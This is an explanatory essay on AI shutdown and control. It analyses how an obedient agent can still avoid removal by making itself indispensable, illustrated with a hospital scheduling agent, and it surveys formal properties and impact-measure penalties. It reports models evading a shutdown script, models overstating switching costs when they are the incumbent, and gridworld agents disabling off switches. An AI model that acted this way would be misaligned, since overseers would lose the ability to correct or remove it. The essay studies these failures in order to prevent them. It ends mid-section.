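# Penalizing an AI agent for raising the human cost of shutting it down

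## Why an obedient agent can still be too costly to shut down

An AI agent can obey every instruction to stop and still become very hard to remove, because people come to depend on it. For example, a hospital might have an agent schedule its operating theatres. The agent assigns each patient a theatre, day, surgeon and instruments, and reworks the list when an emergency arrives or a nurse calls in sick. If a manager switches it off, it stops at once. Two years later, the clerks who used to build the lists have moved to other jobs, and the lists have grown so tightly packed that nobody on the staff can repair one by hand. Stopping the agent on a Monday morning now means cancelling Monday's operations and most of Tuesday's. So no manager stops it, even after the surgeons notice that it keeps pushing long, urgent cases behind short, routine ones.

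*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways people could lose control of AI, describes how an organisation can keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet find intervening increasingly difficult because it has no workable alternative. It lists precautions such as independent fallback systems and rehearsed changeover procedures. Another remedy is to change the agent's objective. Designers would measure the removal cost, meaning what people lose if they shut the agent down now rather than leave it running, and subtract a penalty from the objective whenever the agent raises that cost.

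### Terms

An *agent* is a program that repeatedly observes its situation and picks an action, in this case a change to the theatre list. Its *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. A *reward* is the number the designers' scoring rule gives each step, for example a point for every completed operation and a deduction for every hour of overtime. Training selects policies that earn a high total reward. Since nobody can predict emergencies, designers judge a policy by its *expected value*, written $E[\ldots]$, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A list with an 80% chance of ten completed operations and a 20% chance of six has an expected value of 9.2.

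A *counterfactual* is a course of events that did not happen but would have happened if something specific had been different. An example is how many patients the hospital would have treated this week if the manager had switched the agent off on Monday. Any statement about removal cost involves a counterfactual, because it compares what happens when the agent runs with what happens when it does not, and only one of the two occurs. An *impact measure* is a number for how much an agent's action changes the world or what people can achieve in it. The designers subtract this number from the agent's reward to penalize large changes.

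### The shutdown problem

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) defines the problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, do not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue goals competently. The last condition is included because developers want useful agents, and some will build them even if nobody can make them safe to switch off.

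An agent can reach most goals more easily if it keeps running. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) models this as a game in which a human can press a robot's off switch and the robot can disable the switch. The paper shows that a robot that takes its reward function for granted has an incentive to disable the switch unless the human is perfectly rational. This incentive doesn't require a survival instinct, because a robot that maximizes expected reward gets none while it is off.

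An agent can avoid being shut down without disabling the switch. The theatre agent leaves the switch alone but makes the consequences of using it worse, so people become less likely to use it. Formal work on the shutdown problem can easily miss this route. In the setting of Thornley's first theorem, for instance, the agent's choice affects only the probability that someone presses the button, not what happens after a press. (He loosens this restriction for a later theorem.) It is also unclear whether the theatre agent has "tried" to prevent anything. It may have packed the lists tightly only because tight lists score well, with the hospital's dependence as a by-product.

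Broader definitions do not obviously help. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (David Thorstad, 2026) sets out the four criteria that Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015 for "corrigible" agents, meaning agents that accept correction. Such agents tolerate attempts to alter them or turn them off, do not deceive or manipulate their programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' ability to shut the system down as it evolves. The theatre agent arguably meets all four. The hospital can still switch it off but is no longer willing to.

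### Obedience, vigilance and caution

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) models this kind of dependence explicitly. In the model, the agent acts ($D_1$), the human decides whether to ask for shutdown ($H$, where $H=0$ is a request to stop), and then the agent responds ($D_2$). The variable $S$ equals 0 if the agent has really stopped, together with any helper programs it has launched. The human's utility, $U$, measures how well off people end up, with zero marking a neutral level. The modeller can shift the utility scale to put zero at whatever level people require.

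One round of this model can represent a single moment in a long deployment. $D_2$ is then the agent's decision at that moment and $D_1$ is everything it did before, which for the hospital means two years of scheduling. Carey and Everitt distinguish the response $D_2$ from the shutdown event $S$ because an agent may agree to stop but be unable to, if it has handed its work to other programs that will not stop. A human may also shut the agent down without waiting for a response.

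The first property they define is obedience:

$$P^{\pi}(S=0 \mid do(H=0)) = 1$$

$do(H=0)$ means setting the human's request to "stop", whether or not the human would have made that request. An obedient agent is therefore certain to shut down on request, even when nobody would normally ask.

Obedience is worth little if the human never asks at the right time, so the second property, vigilance, concerns the human:

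$$E^{\pi}[U \mid pa^{H}] < E^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid pa^{H}] \;\Rightarrow\; H=0$$

Here $pa^{H}$ is the information the human has when deciding, and $U_{S=0}$ is the utility people would get if the agent stopped. A vigilant human asks the agent to stop whenever people can expect to be worse off with it running than with it stopped. A human who asks more often than necessary still counts as vigilant. The agent must also not create situations in which the human stops being vigilant.

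Carey and Everitt point out that an obedient agent and a vigilant human are not enough for control. The vigilance condition compares letting the agent run with stopping it *now*, and the agent's earlier actions have affected both outcomes. Suppose, in arbitrary units where 0 is neutral, that people can expect a utility of −2 if the agent carries on and −5 if they stop it. The agent is doing harm, but stopping it would do more, so a vigilant human need not ask it to stop and an obedient agent has no request to obey. The agent has avoided shutdown by making itself indispensable, without anyone lying, disobeying or making a mistake.

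Carey and Everitt also describe vigilance more loosely, as requesting shutdown whenever letting the agent proceed has negative expected utility. By that definition, the human would shut the agent down to avoid an expected utility of −2 and get −5 instead, which seems like poor oversight. The formula better describes a sensible overseer, and under it the human lets the agent continue.

To close the gap they add a third property, caution:

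$$E^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$$

An agent is cautious if shutting it down leaves people at or above the neutral level in expectation. The agent in the example fails, because stopping it leads to −5. Carey and Everitt call a policy *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious, and they prove that any such policy gives people non-negative expected utility. The proof is short and makes plain what caution contributes. Divide the situations that might arise into those where stopping is better for people and those where it is not. In the first group the vigilant human asks, the obedient agent stops, and people get exactly what stopping gives them. In the second group people do at least as well with the agent running as they would by stopping it. Averaging over both groups gives

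$$E^{\pi}[U] \geq E^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0.$$

Obedience and vigilance establish the first inequality, and only caution establishes the second. Without caution, the chain guarantees only that people do no worse than they would by removing the agent, no matter how bad removal has become.

Two details of the caution condition matter when turning it into a penalty. First, it concerns the level people fall to after shutdown and ignores how far they fall. An agent that lifts people to +8 and would leave them at 0 is cautious, although they would lose 8 units if it were shut down. This is one reason to split the removal cost into parts before penalizing any of it. Second, the condition is an average. Carey and Everitt describe a cautious agent as one that people can "always" shut down without disutility, but the formula takes the expectation over all situations together. A theatre agent could therefore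 satisfy the condition even if its removal, though harmless or even a slight relief in most weeks, would be disastrous during a winter flu wave.

### Why non-obstruction leaves the gap open

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, suggested an alternative standard, *non-obstruction*, as what people really want from a corrigible agent. Carey and Everitt explain it by asking whether the agent would still obey if people came to want something else. In their formal version, a policy weakly outperforms shutdown if people can expect to do at least as well under it as by shutting the agent down, that is, if $E^{\pi}[U] \geq E^{\pi}[U_{S=0}]$. The designer lists other utility functions that the human might have had, each paired with the change in behaviour that would go with it. The policy is non-obstructive with respect to that list if it weakly outperforms shutdown in every case.

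This standard is attractive because it does not depend on the designers having guessed people's values correctly. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance, two of their three properties, if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change of values and behaviour that leaves the human's vigilance intact. The third property, caution, is not part of the equivalence because an agent can outperform shutdown without being cautious.

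The problem is that the test compares keeping the agent with $U_{S=0}$, which is what people get by stopping it after it has already acted. Any damage to their ability to manage alone lowers $U_{S=0}$ and makes the test easier to pass. Each scheduling clerk who leaves the hospital has this effect. The agent passes comfortably because keeping it yields −2, while shutting it down yields −5. It might also pass if the hospital's managers decided tomorrow that they cared about urgent cases above all. They might still get more urgent cases treated by keeping the agent than by facing a week with no lists, and the agent would then count as non-obstructive for that goal as well.

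### Evidence from language models

Tests on language models, the systems behind current chatbots and software agents, have found some open resistance to shutdown, mostly under artificial conditions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), a review of studies available up to August 2025, rates the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence and not a probability. Thorstad notes that in the test he considers most comprehensive, some capable models got around a shutdown script to finish a task, and that clearer instructions removed most of this behaviour.

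Resisting a shutdown already under way differs from raising the human cost of shutdown in advance. Both self-preservation studies that Uuk and colleagues assessed staged an acute crisis, and neither tested what the reviewers call "long-horizon preventive action". No published experiment appears to have measured whether an agent raises the human cost of its own shutdown, though developers may have run such tests privately.

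The closest experiment looks at what models *claim* about the cost of shutdown. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios in which an organisation must decide whether to replace one AI system with another that scores slightly better on average. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as the candidate, with the same figures both times. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system in the first role but installing the new one in the second. Most models did so in more than 40% of scenarios, and the rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4. As the incumbent, the biased models often cited "switching costs" and operational risks that appeared nowhere in the scenario, but they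 dismissed the same costs as the candidate.

An inflated estimate of the cost of shutdown is a problem for vigilance, because a human who believes it may fail to ask for a shutdown that would do good. Better information would fix that. But the cost of removing the theatre agent is real, so even a perfectly informed manager would leave it running.

### A remedy in outline

Established methods for making agents easier to shut down do not make them cautious either. *Utility indifference* gives an agent a compensating reward so that it gains nothing by seeking or avoiding shutdown, and *causal indifference* has the agent plan as if its actions could not influence the human's request. Carey and Everitt give conditions under which each method yields at least a weak form of shutdown instructability, but both sets of conditions include caution. For utility indifference, they assume that *every* available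 policy is cautious, which is plainly false in a hospital that can lose its clerks. Causal indifference removes the agent's motive to make itself indispensable just to prevent a shutdown request, but it does not prevent dependence that grows as a by-product of good scheduling.

Carey and Everitt offer an algorithm that writes caution and the other two properties directly into the agent's program as constraints. They concede a basic difficulty with this approach, which is that caution refers to people's true utility function. Designers who had that function could build an agent to maximize it and would have much less need to request a shutdown.

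They therefore look to methods that need less knowledge of what people value. In a single sentence, they name two kinds of impact measure, attainable utility preservation and "future task" penalties, as ways to favour actions whose effects are small or reversible. They give no algorithm for applying either to caution. A designer at the hospital would still have to decide whose abilities the penalty should track, what course of events to compare the agent's actions with, and how many completed operations would justify a given rise in removal cost.

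## What the cost of removal consists of

When a hospital switches off its theatre agent, it loses the good lists the agent produced. It may also end up with worse lists than it had before it bought the agent, because the clerks who could plan by hand have left or fallen out of practice. Both losses make the manager reluctant to switch the agent off, but only the second leaves the hospital worse off than if it had never had one.

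### Splitting the cost in two

To separate these losses, a designer needs three levels of how well off people are, each an expected value over the same stretch of time. $V_{\text{run}}$ is the level with the agent running. The *fallback level*, $V_{\text{fall}}$, is the level once people have removed the agent, given everything it did before. The *never-deployed level*, $V_0$, is where people would be now if nobody had ever put the agent to work. The removal cost is $V_{\text{run}} - V_{\text{fall}}$. Adding and subtracting $V_0$ gives

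$$\underbrace{V_{\text{run}} - V_{\text{fall}}}_{\text{removal cost}} \;=\; \underbrace{(V_{\text{run}} - V_0)}_{\text{forgone service}} \;+\; \underbrace{(V_0 - V_{\text{fall}})}_{\text{fallback damage}}$$

The cost of removal has two parts. *Forgone service* is the agent's benefit while it runs, measured from the never-deployed level. *Fallback damage* is how far the fallback level has fallen below the never-deployed level. This split follows arithmetically from the definitions, not from the literature, so it holds for any agent and any numbers.

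Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that removing an AI system seldom restores the conditions that existed before it, which gives some reason to expect fallback damage in practice. Organisations often expect human skill to return by itself, then find that skilled staff are scarce and that nobody remembers the unwritten parts of the job. The evidence from Frimpong's two cases is thin. One is a hiring tool that Amazon dropped, and he concedes that no independent account exists of how recruiters worked afterwards. The other is the Dutch tax authority's fraud scoring of childcare benefit claims. An official inquiry documented lasting harm to families, but the system did that harm while it ran, which is different from leaving an office unable to work without it.

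### Four ways of running the theatres

Suppose the agent could run the hospital's theatres in four ways. The figures are invented and measure value to patients and staff over a year, on a scale where a hospital that never had an agent scores 100.

| Way | What the agent does | Running | After removal | Removal cost | Forgone service | Fallback damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Holds the schedule alone, while the human planners lose practice | 162 | 70 | 92 | 62 | 30 |
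| B | Documents the schedule, while the planners keep practising | 160 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| C | Works as in B and also builds tools that people keep | 150 | 115 | 35 | 50 | −15 |
| D | Does nothing | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A manager who watches only the daily lists will barely notice the difference between A and B. Way A is 2 units a year better while the agent runs and 30 units a year worse once it stops. An agent rewarded only for the value it delivers while running therefore has a reason to choose A, even if nothing in its objective refers to shutdown. Way B is roughly Way A plus the precautions listed in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, such as retained expertise and tested changeovers.

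In Way C, one of the tools might be a record of how long each surgeon's operations actually take, which the planners can keep using without the agent. Building such tools leaves the agent less time for the daily lists, so it delivers 150 units instead of the 160 it could have delivered. When the agent is removed, the hospital keeps 15 of the 50 units it added, so the fallback damage is negative and people lose only the other 35.

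The never-deployed level cancels out of the total, but designers must specify it because it determines how much of the total counts as forgone service and how much as damage. Suppose the hospital runs an agent in Way A for two years, replaces it with a near-identical one from another vendor, and starts measuring again. Without any agent it could now manage only 70. If it adopts 70 as the new never-deployed level, the removal cost is still 92, but all of it counts as forgone service and none as damage. Alex Turner, who proposed non-obstruction, describes a similar problem with a series of programs that each maximize clicks on advertisements. Each new program looks fairly harmless compared with a world that the earlier ones have already made worse. He recommends using the world before any of them as the baseline.

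### How much harm an overseer will tolerate

Now suppose the manager discovers that the agent has been pushing urgent cases back. Nobody had counted this harm, and it comes to $x$ units a year. With the agent running, the hospital is really at $V_{\text{run}} - x$. If the harm ends when the agent stops, switching it off takes the hospital to $V_{\text{fall}}$. A vigilant manager in Carey and Everitt's sense stops it when

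$$V_{\text{run}} - x < V_{\text{fall}}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad x > V_{\text{run}} - V_{\text{fall}}.$$

The removal cost is therefore the largest harm that a well-informed, well-meaning overseer will tolerate. The manager tolerates up to 92 units of harm a year in Way A, 60 in Way B, 35 in Way C and none in Way D.

With a harm of 80 in either case, the hospital in Way A is at 82 with the agent and would fall to 70 if the manager removed it, so the manager is right to keep it, although the hospital would be at 100 if it had never bought one. In Way B, the hospital is at 80 with the agent and would be at 100 without it, so the manager switches it off.

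The identity explains the difference. People become worse off than if they had never deployed the agent once the harm exceeds the forgone service, but shutting it down is worthwhile only once the harm exceeds the whole removal cost. The gap between these two points equals the fallback damage. In Way A the gap runs from 62 to 92, and for any harm in that range the hospital does better to keep an agent it should never have bought. Way B has no gap. In Way C the order reverses, and for a harm between 35 and 50 the manager shuts down an agent that still leaves the hospital better off than if it had never had one, because the tools the agent leaves behind are worth more than its continued service minus the harm.

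This calculation assumes that the harm stops when the agent does. Frimpong points out that a system's outputs can stay in an organisation's records and distort later decisions. If the theatre agent has marked urgent patients as routine in their files, some will keep waiting too long after it stops. If a quarter of the harm continues after the agent stops, stopping it prevents only three quarters of $x$, and the tolerated harm rises by a third, to 80 in Way B and about 123 in Way A.

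Real managers may keep an agent running even longer. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a hazard analysis method from systems engineering, describes controllers who recognise that an AI system should go offline but are unwilling to act. Some of their reasons, such as disruption to critical services, belong in the removal cost. Others are personal, as when decision-makers have staked their reputation on the project and resist admitting that it has gone wrong. A manager who campaigned for the theatre agent might keep it in Way B with a harm of 70, even though the hospital would gain 10 by stopping it.

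### What caution permits

Carey and Everitt's caution condition requires that shutdown leave people at or above a neutral level in expectation, so it depends only on the fallback level. If the hospital sets neutral at 100, Way A fails with 70, Way B passes with exactly 100, Way C passes with 115, and Way D also passes. If neutral is set at the never-deployed level, the condition requires expected fallback damage to be zero or less.

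Other choices of neutral give odd results. A hospital that set it at 60 would permit Way A. One that set it at 110 would permit only Way C, and an agent that did nothing would break the rule because it had left no lasting improvement. The never-deployed level is the natural choice for a rule against making people more dependent. Even then, caution does not limit forgone service, so the manager in Way B would still lose 60 units a year by using the switch.

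### Whether earned indispensability is a problem

The agent in Way B is hard to give up because it does the work well. It has done nothing to weaken the hospital, and people disagree about whether its designers should penalize it for being hard to give up.

One position is that a penalty should cover only fallback damage, because losing a good service is a legitimate reason to keep an agent. The hospital paid for that service. In Way B, the manager's threshold is also correct, because it falls at the point where the hospital would have done better never to buy the agent. And if only removal cost mattered, the best agent in the table would be the one that does nothing.

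*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) is more permissive in one respect, because it treats delegation as harmless when the delegate is reliable and the skill it displaces matters only in limited contexts. That view could also excuse some lost skill, but not in theatre planning, where the planners' skill matters a great deal on the day the agent stops. The paper also cites trials in which people who lost an AI assistant without warning solved 57% of fraction problems, against 73% for people who never had one.

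The opposing position is that any large removal cost weakens oversight, however it arose. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that each gain in efficiency entrenches dependence on AI, until switching it off becomes prohibitively costly. It compares AI infrastructure with the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense costs. The grid became indispensable without undermining anyone, because the supply was good and people built homes, factories and hospitals that need electricity.

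Managers rarely know the size of a hidden harm, so suppose the manager in the theatre example only suspects one of 200 units a year and must either stop the agent or let it run. Stopping is worthwhile if the probability of the harm times 200 exceeds the removal cost. The manager would need to be more than 46% sure in Way A, 30% sure in Way B and 17.5% sure in Way C. A larger removal cost therefore means the manager needs stronger evidence to intervene, whether the cost comes from good service or from lost skills. Requiring stronger evidence before stopping a valuable service is sensible when evidence is easy to get. But if the agent itself compiles the waiting-time reports, the manager may never become even 30% sure.

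Good service can also cause fallback damage. Suppose a neighbouring hospital sees how well the theatres run in Way B, closes its own theatres, and sends its patients over. The planners are as practised as ever, but if the agent is removed, the theatres have two hospitals' patients and can handle only one hospital's by hand. The fallback level for the transferred patients is now lower than if the agent had never been used. A penalty on fallback damage would apply only after the neighbour had closed its theatres, and it is debatable whether the agent should be penalized for another hospital's decision.

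Removal isn't always the overseer's choice, either. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) examines a proposal to give an AI the top goal of shutting itself down and a second goal of doing useful work, which it pursues as long as it cannot reach the first. Conitzer finds it disconcerting that such an AI might help with many things for a long time, until people depend on it completely, and then discover how to shut itself down. People would suffer the whole loss even though nobody had resisted oversight. A vendor's bankruptcy could do the same to the hospital. The split still matters here, since the hospital returns to 100 if Way B ends suddenly but goes to 70 if Way A does.

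Both positions can accept that an agent can help people without making them dependent on it. Turner remarks that an AI could empower people who have opposite goals by giving them a lot of money and then shutting itself off. In the hospital's units, such an agent might raise people to 150 and leave them there when it goes. Its forgone service would be 50, its fallback damage −50 and its removal cost zero. A penalty on the whole removal cost therefore discourages help that ends when the agent does, but it need not discourage help in general. It would favour Way C over Way B.

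An agent can follow Turner's example only so far. A gift of money is worth only what people can do with it, and some services cannot be left behind. When a surgeon falls ill, for example, someone or something has to rearrange that day's operations. If the agent does this better than any planner with good tools, part of its benefit will always be lost when it is removed.

The case for penalizing fallback damage is stronger, because only that damage can make it sensible to keep an agent that people would have been better off without. Whether to penalize forgone service as well depends on how reliably the overseer can detect harm. Penalizing it mostly discourages useful work when independent checks are good, but a smaller penalty seems reasonable when the overseer sees little except what the agent reports, since a removal cost of 60 could then let a fault persist for years.

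### What to settle before measuring

A figure such as 92 means little until designers specify the removal it refers to. A case from June 2026 shows how much the word "removal" leaves open. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, and Fable 5 was back worldwide on July 1.

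Designers first have to decide whose losses count. The order concerned foreign nationals, but Americans also lost the models, so an official who counted only foreign nationals' losses would have underestimated the cost. At the hospital, patients with short, routine cases may gain most from the agent while patients with long, urgent ones bear the hidden harm, and a single total would not show this difference. The vendor loses its licence fee when the hospital stops the agent, but the hospital saves the same amount, so the fee cancels out if designers count both. The fee can still sway the decision if only the vendor decides whether the agent keeps running.

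The period over which the removal cost is measured matters because people recover. The Fable withdrawal lasted 19 days, and a loss over 19 days is a poor guide to a permanent one. Suppose that after removal in Way A the hospital runs at an annual rate of 40 in the first quarter, then 60, 80 and 100 as the planners relearn the job, which gives the yearly average of 70 in the table. The removal cost is 122 at an annual rate over the first quarter alone, but it averages 77 a year over two years if the hospital stays at 100 after the first year. Extending the period beyond the first year leaves the total fallback damage at 30 and adds 62 of forgone service every year, so a long period makes the damage look small beside the service. If the planners never relearn the job, the damage keeps growing too.

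Advance notice of a shutdown can greatly change the fallback level. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern Time and that the company had to disable the models abruptly. Carey and Everitt warn that directly switching off a system in charge of an electricity network may be dangerous, and they suggest that shutdown should ideally return control to the user responsibly. With six weeks' notice, the hospital's planners could rebuild the lists while the agent still ran, and the fallback level in Way A might be 90 instead of 70. But patients would also endure six more weeks of any harm the agent was doing, so when that harm is too urgent to wait, the relevant fallback level is the one without notice.

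Substitutes lower the cost further. Anthropic's customers could still use its other models, and according to Perez, the company argued that other public models had comparable capabilities. If a rival vendor's agent could take over the theatres at once and deliver 150, removing the present agent from Way A would cost only 12, but the planners would be just as out of practice as before. So each agent on the market can have a low removal cost even if the hospital could not manage without any agent.

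For the same reason, designers must say whether people are removing one copy of an agent or every copy. Perez notes that stopping an AI agent at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. If the hospital runs two copies and switches one off, the other takes over and the removal cost is close to zero, but the second copy pushes urgent cases back just as the first did. To find the overseer's threshold, designers have to compare the cost of a removal with the harm that removal would end. Withdrawing every copy ends all the harm, but it costs each hospital more than a single withdrawal would, because fifty hospitals that lose their agents on the same evening will compete for the few freelance planners that one hospital could otherwise hire.

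The figures in the table include losses to the hospital's patients and staff and cover the first year after removal. They assume that the hospital gets no notice, has no rival agent to turn to, and loses every copy of the agent it uses.

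## What existing impact measures register when an agent becomes indispensable

If the theatre agent moves from Way B to Way A, the hospital gains 2 units a year while the agent runs and loses 30 units a year once the agent is gone. If an existing impact measure penalized the agent for this move, designers could adopt it. Researchers published four candidates between 2018 and 2021, but designed them for a different problem, *side effects*, which are harms an agent causes because its reward doesn't mention them. In the standard example, a robot breaks a vase because the vase is on the robot's shortest path.

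The four methods share some terms. At each step the world is in a *state* $s$, a full description of the situation, and the agent takes an *action* $a$. Doing nothing is also an action, written $\varnothing$. A *discount factor*, a number no greater than 1, makes later results count for less. With a factor of 0.9, a result two steps away counts for $0.9^2 = 0.81$ of its value. Most of the experiments used *gridworlds*, small board-like computer games in which the agent moves one square at a time.

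### Relative reachability

One way to measure damage is to count the situations that an agent can no longer bring about. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start by defining how reachable a state $y$ is from a state $x$:

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} E\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent needs to get from $x$ to $y$ under policy $\pi$, and $\gamma_r$ is the discount factor. The maximum is over policies, so reachability depends on the policy that is best at getting from $x$ to $y$. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at $y$ and 0 if it can never reach $y$.

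The impact measure compares the current state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$, for example the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\ 0\big)$$

$S$ is the set of all states, and $|S|$ is the number of states. For each state, the designer subtracts its current reachability from its baseline reachability and replaces any negative result with zero, then averages the results over all states. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus the penalty weight $\lambda$ times this average.

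Suppose a robot stands on the left or right of a room with a vase in the middle. Ignoring the halfway point, there are four states, because the vase can be whole or broken with the robot on either side. Crossing straight through takes one step and breaks the vase, while walking round takes two. Let $\gamma_r$ be 0.9. If the robot had stayed on the left, the two states with a whole vase would have reachability 1 and 0.81. After it crosses straight through, both have reachability 0. The states with a broken vase become easier to reach, so they add nothing to the loss. The average loss over the four states is $(1 + 0.81)/4$, or about 0.45. If the robot walks round, it loses only 0.19 on one state and 0.09 on another, and the average is 0.07.

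In one experiment, a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent can push it into a corner, where it gets permanently stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it aside, where it can still be moved. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents by trial and error over 10,000 rounds, tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300, and averaged the best weight's scores over 20 runs. On a scale where 0 means the box ends up in the corner and 1 is ideal, agents without a penalty scored 0. So did agents with a simpler penalty for being unable to return to the baseline state, because either push makes an exact return impossible. Agents with the relative reachability penalty scored close to 1.

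Another test gave the agent a chance to disable its own off switch. Agents with the formula above disabled it when the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted. The formula did not penalize this, because staying on does not reduce what an agent can reach. A variant that also penalized increases in reachability prevented agents from disabling the switch.

For the theatre agent, the outcome depends first on how designers describe the hospital. If the description covers only patients, theatres, rotas and instruments, the planners' loss of practice doesn't reduce the agent's ability to arrange any of these, so the agent incurs no penalty for moving to Way A.

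If the description also records whether the planners are in practice, losing that practice resembles breaking the vase, and the agent is penalized. But the size of the penalty has little to do with the 30 units of fallback damage. In the earlier figures, the planners relearn the job in about nine months, or 270 days. If one step is a day and $\gamma_r$ is 0.99, a state 270 days away has a reachability of 0.07, so the penalty is almost as large as for a permanent loss. If $\gamma_r$ is 0.999, the reachability is 0.76 and the penalty is far smaller. Without discounting, there is no penalty, because the agent could eventually get the planners back into practice.

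The average also gives every state equal weight, so a yes-or-no entry for the planners' skill counts as much as one for whether a notice board still hangs in the corridor. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning different weights from human feedback. Krakovna said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an impact measure probably cannot be useful if it ignores what people value.

Even with better weights, the formula would track the agent's abilities, because reachability is a maximum over the agent's policies. If the agent could retrain the planners in a week, the formula would count the hospital as nearly undamaged, even though a manager who had just removed the agent could no longer use it to retrain anyone.

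### Attainable utility preservation

Alex Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, tracks goals instead of states. The designer chooses a set of auxiliary goals $R_1, \ldots, R_n$, which may be random. For each one, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the attainable utility after action $a$, meaning the best expected score the agent could reach on that goal if it took action $a$ now and then pursued only that goal. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, add up how much an action changes these scores:

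$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

They divide the sum by a scale, such as the total the agent could score after doing nothing, because the units of the auxiliary goals are arbitrary:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_{i} Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

$R(s,a)$ is the ordinary reward. Suppose the agent could score 10, 6 and 4 on three auxiliary goals after doing nothing, and 10, 3 and 5 after acting. The changes are 0, 3 and 1, which add up to 4. Dividing by the scale, 20, gives 0.2, so with the experiments' default $\lambda$ of 0.67 the action lowers the agent's reward by 0.134.

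The penalty counts gains in what an agent can achieve as much as losses, because a penalty on losses alone would let the agent avoid shutdown without being penalized. An agent that is off can achieve none of its goals, so one that avoids an expected shutdown can achieve far more than if it had done nothing.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds with 30 random auxiliary goals. Each gridworld tested for one fault, such as bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, or rescuing a vase and then putting it back in danger. The full method avoided all five faults. An agent without a penalty showed three of them, and relative reachability with its original settings showed two, including disabling the switch. In the gridworld with the box, five random goals were enough to keep the agent from pushing the box into the corner. Turner and colleagues take this as a sign that an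 action that interferes with one goal tends to interfere with many others, including goals nobody listed.

A simplified version failed the off-switch test for a reason that also matters for slow effects such as lost skill. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives one point for every step the agent is on, and the discount factor is 0.996. If the agent disables the switch now, it can collect $1/(1-0.996) = 250$ points. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step and collect 249. The penalty is therefore 1, although the agent would lose nearly all of its 250 points if it were shut down. To catch the delayed effect, the full version forecasts what happens if the agent acts once and then stays idle until step 9. It compares that forecast with one in which the agent stays idle throughout.

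The method later worked in a much larger setting. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested it in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earns points for building or removing some patterns, but its reward ignores the fragile green patterns nearby. The researchers used a single auxiliary goal, from a neural network that compresses the game screen into one number. They compared agents with the penalty to the same kind of learner without it.

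| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Damage to green patterns, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns (easy) | Higher | 28% |
| Removing patterns (easy) | About the same | About 75% |
| Building patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

These are good results for an agent that had not been told about green patterns. Overman and Bayati (2026) have since adapted the penalty to language-model agents in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They replace attainable utilities with scores from weaker overseers, so the effects the penalty registers depend on what those overseers assess.

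The original method measures only the agent's own attainable utilities. The SafeLife paper states that its authors "neither assume nor model the presence of another agent". It also warns that an agent's distant effects on the world may not show up in its own auxiliary scores. The planners' loss of practice is such an effect, since the agent can complete as many operations or shorten as many queues whether or not anyone else could. This loss therefore does not directly add to the agent's penalty for moving to Way A.

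The agent might still incur a penalty indirectly. Suppose it predicts a 20% chance that the manager will soon remove it in Way B but only a 5% chance in Way A, because removing it is harder there. If an agent that is off achieves nothing, choosing Way A raises its attainable utility on every goal from 80% to 95% of what it would be with no risk of removal. The change divided by the scale is $0.15/0.80$, or about 0.19, so the agent does incur a penalty for making itself harder to remove.

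Designers could not rely on this. The forecast has to extend far enough ahead to include the manager's changed decision, and a day's practice that a planner misses today may not affect that decision for months. The agent also needs a good model of the manager. And since the penalty covers changes in both directions, making itself easier to remove would be penalized almost as heavily as the reverse. If the agent undid the harm by retraining the planners and moving from Way A back to Way B, its attainable utilities would fall from 95% to 80%, a ratio of about 0.16.

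### Whether such plans are safe to stop

When Turner proposed the method in 2018, he wanted an impact measure to penalize plans that would do great damage if someone disabled the agent halfway through. He believed his measure met this standard, and a debate followed about what happens after something has gone wrong.

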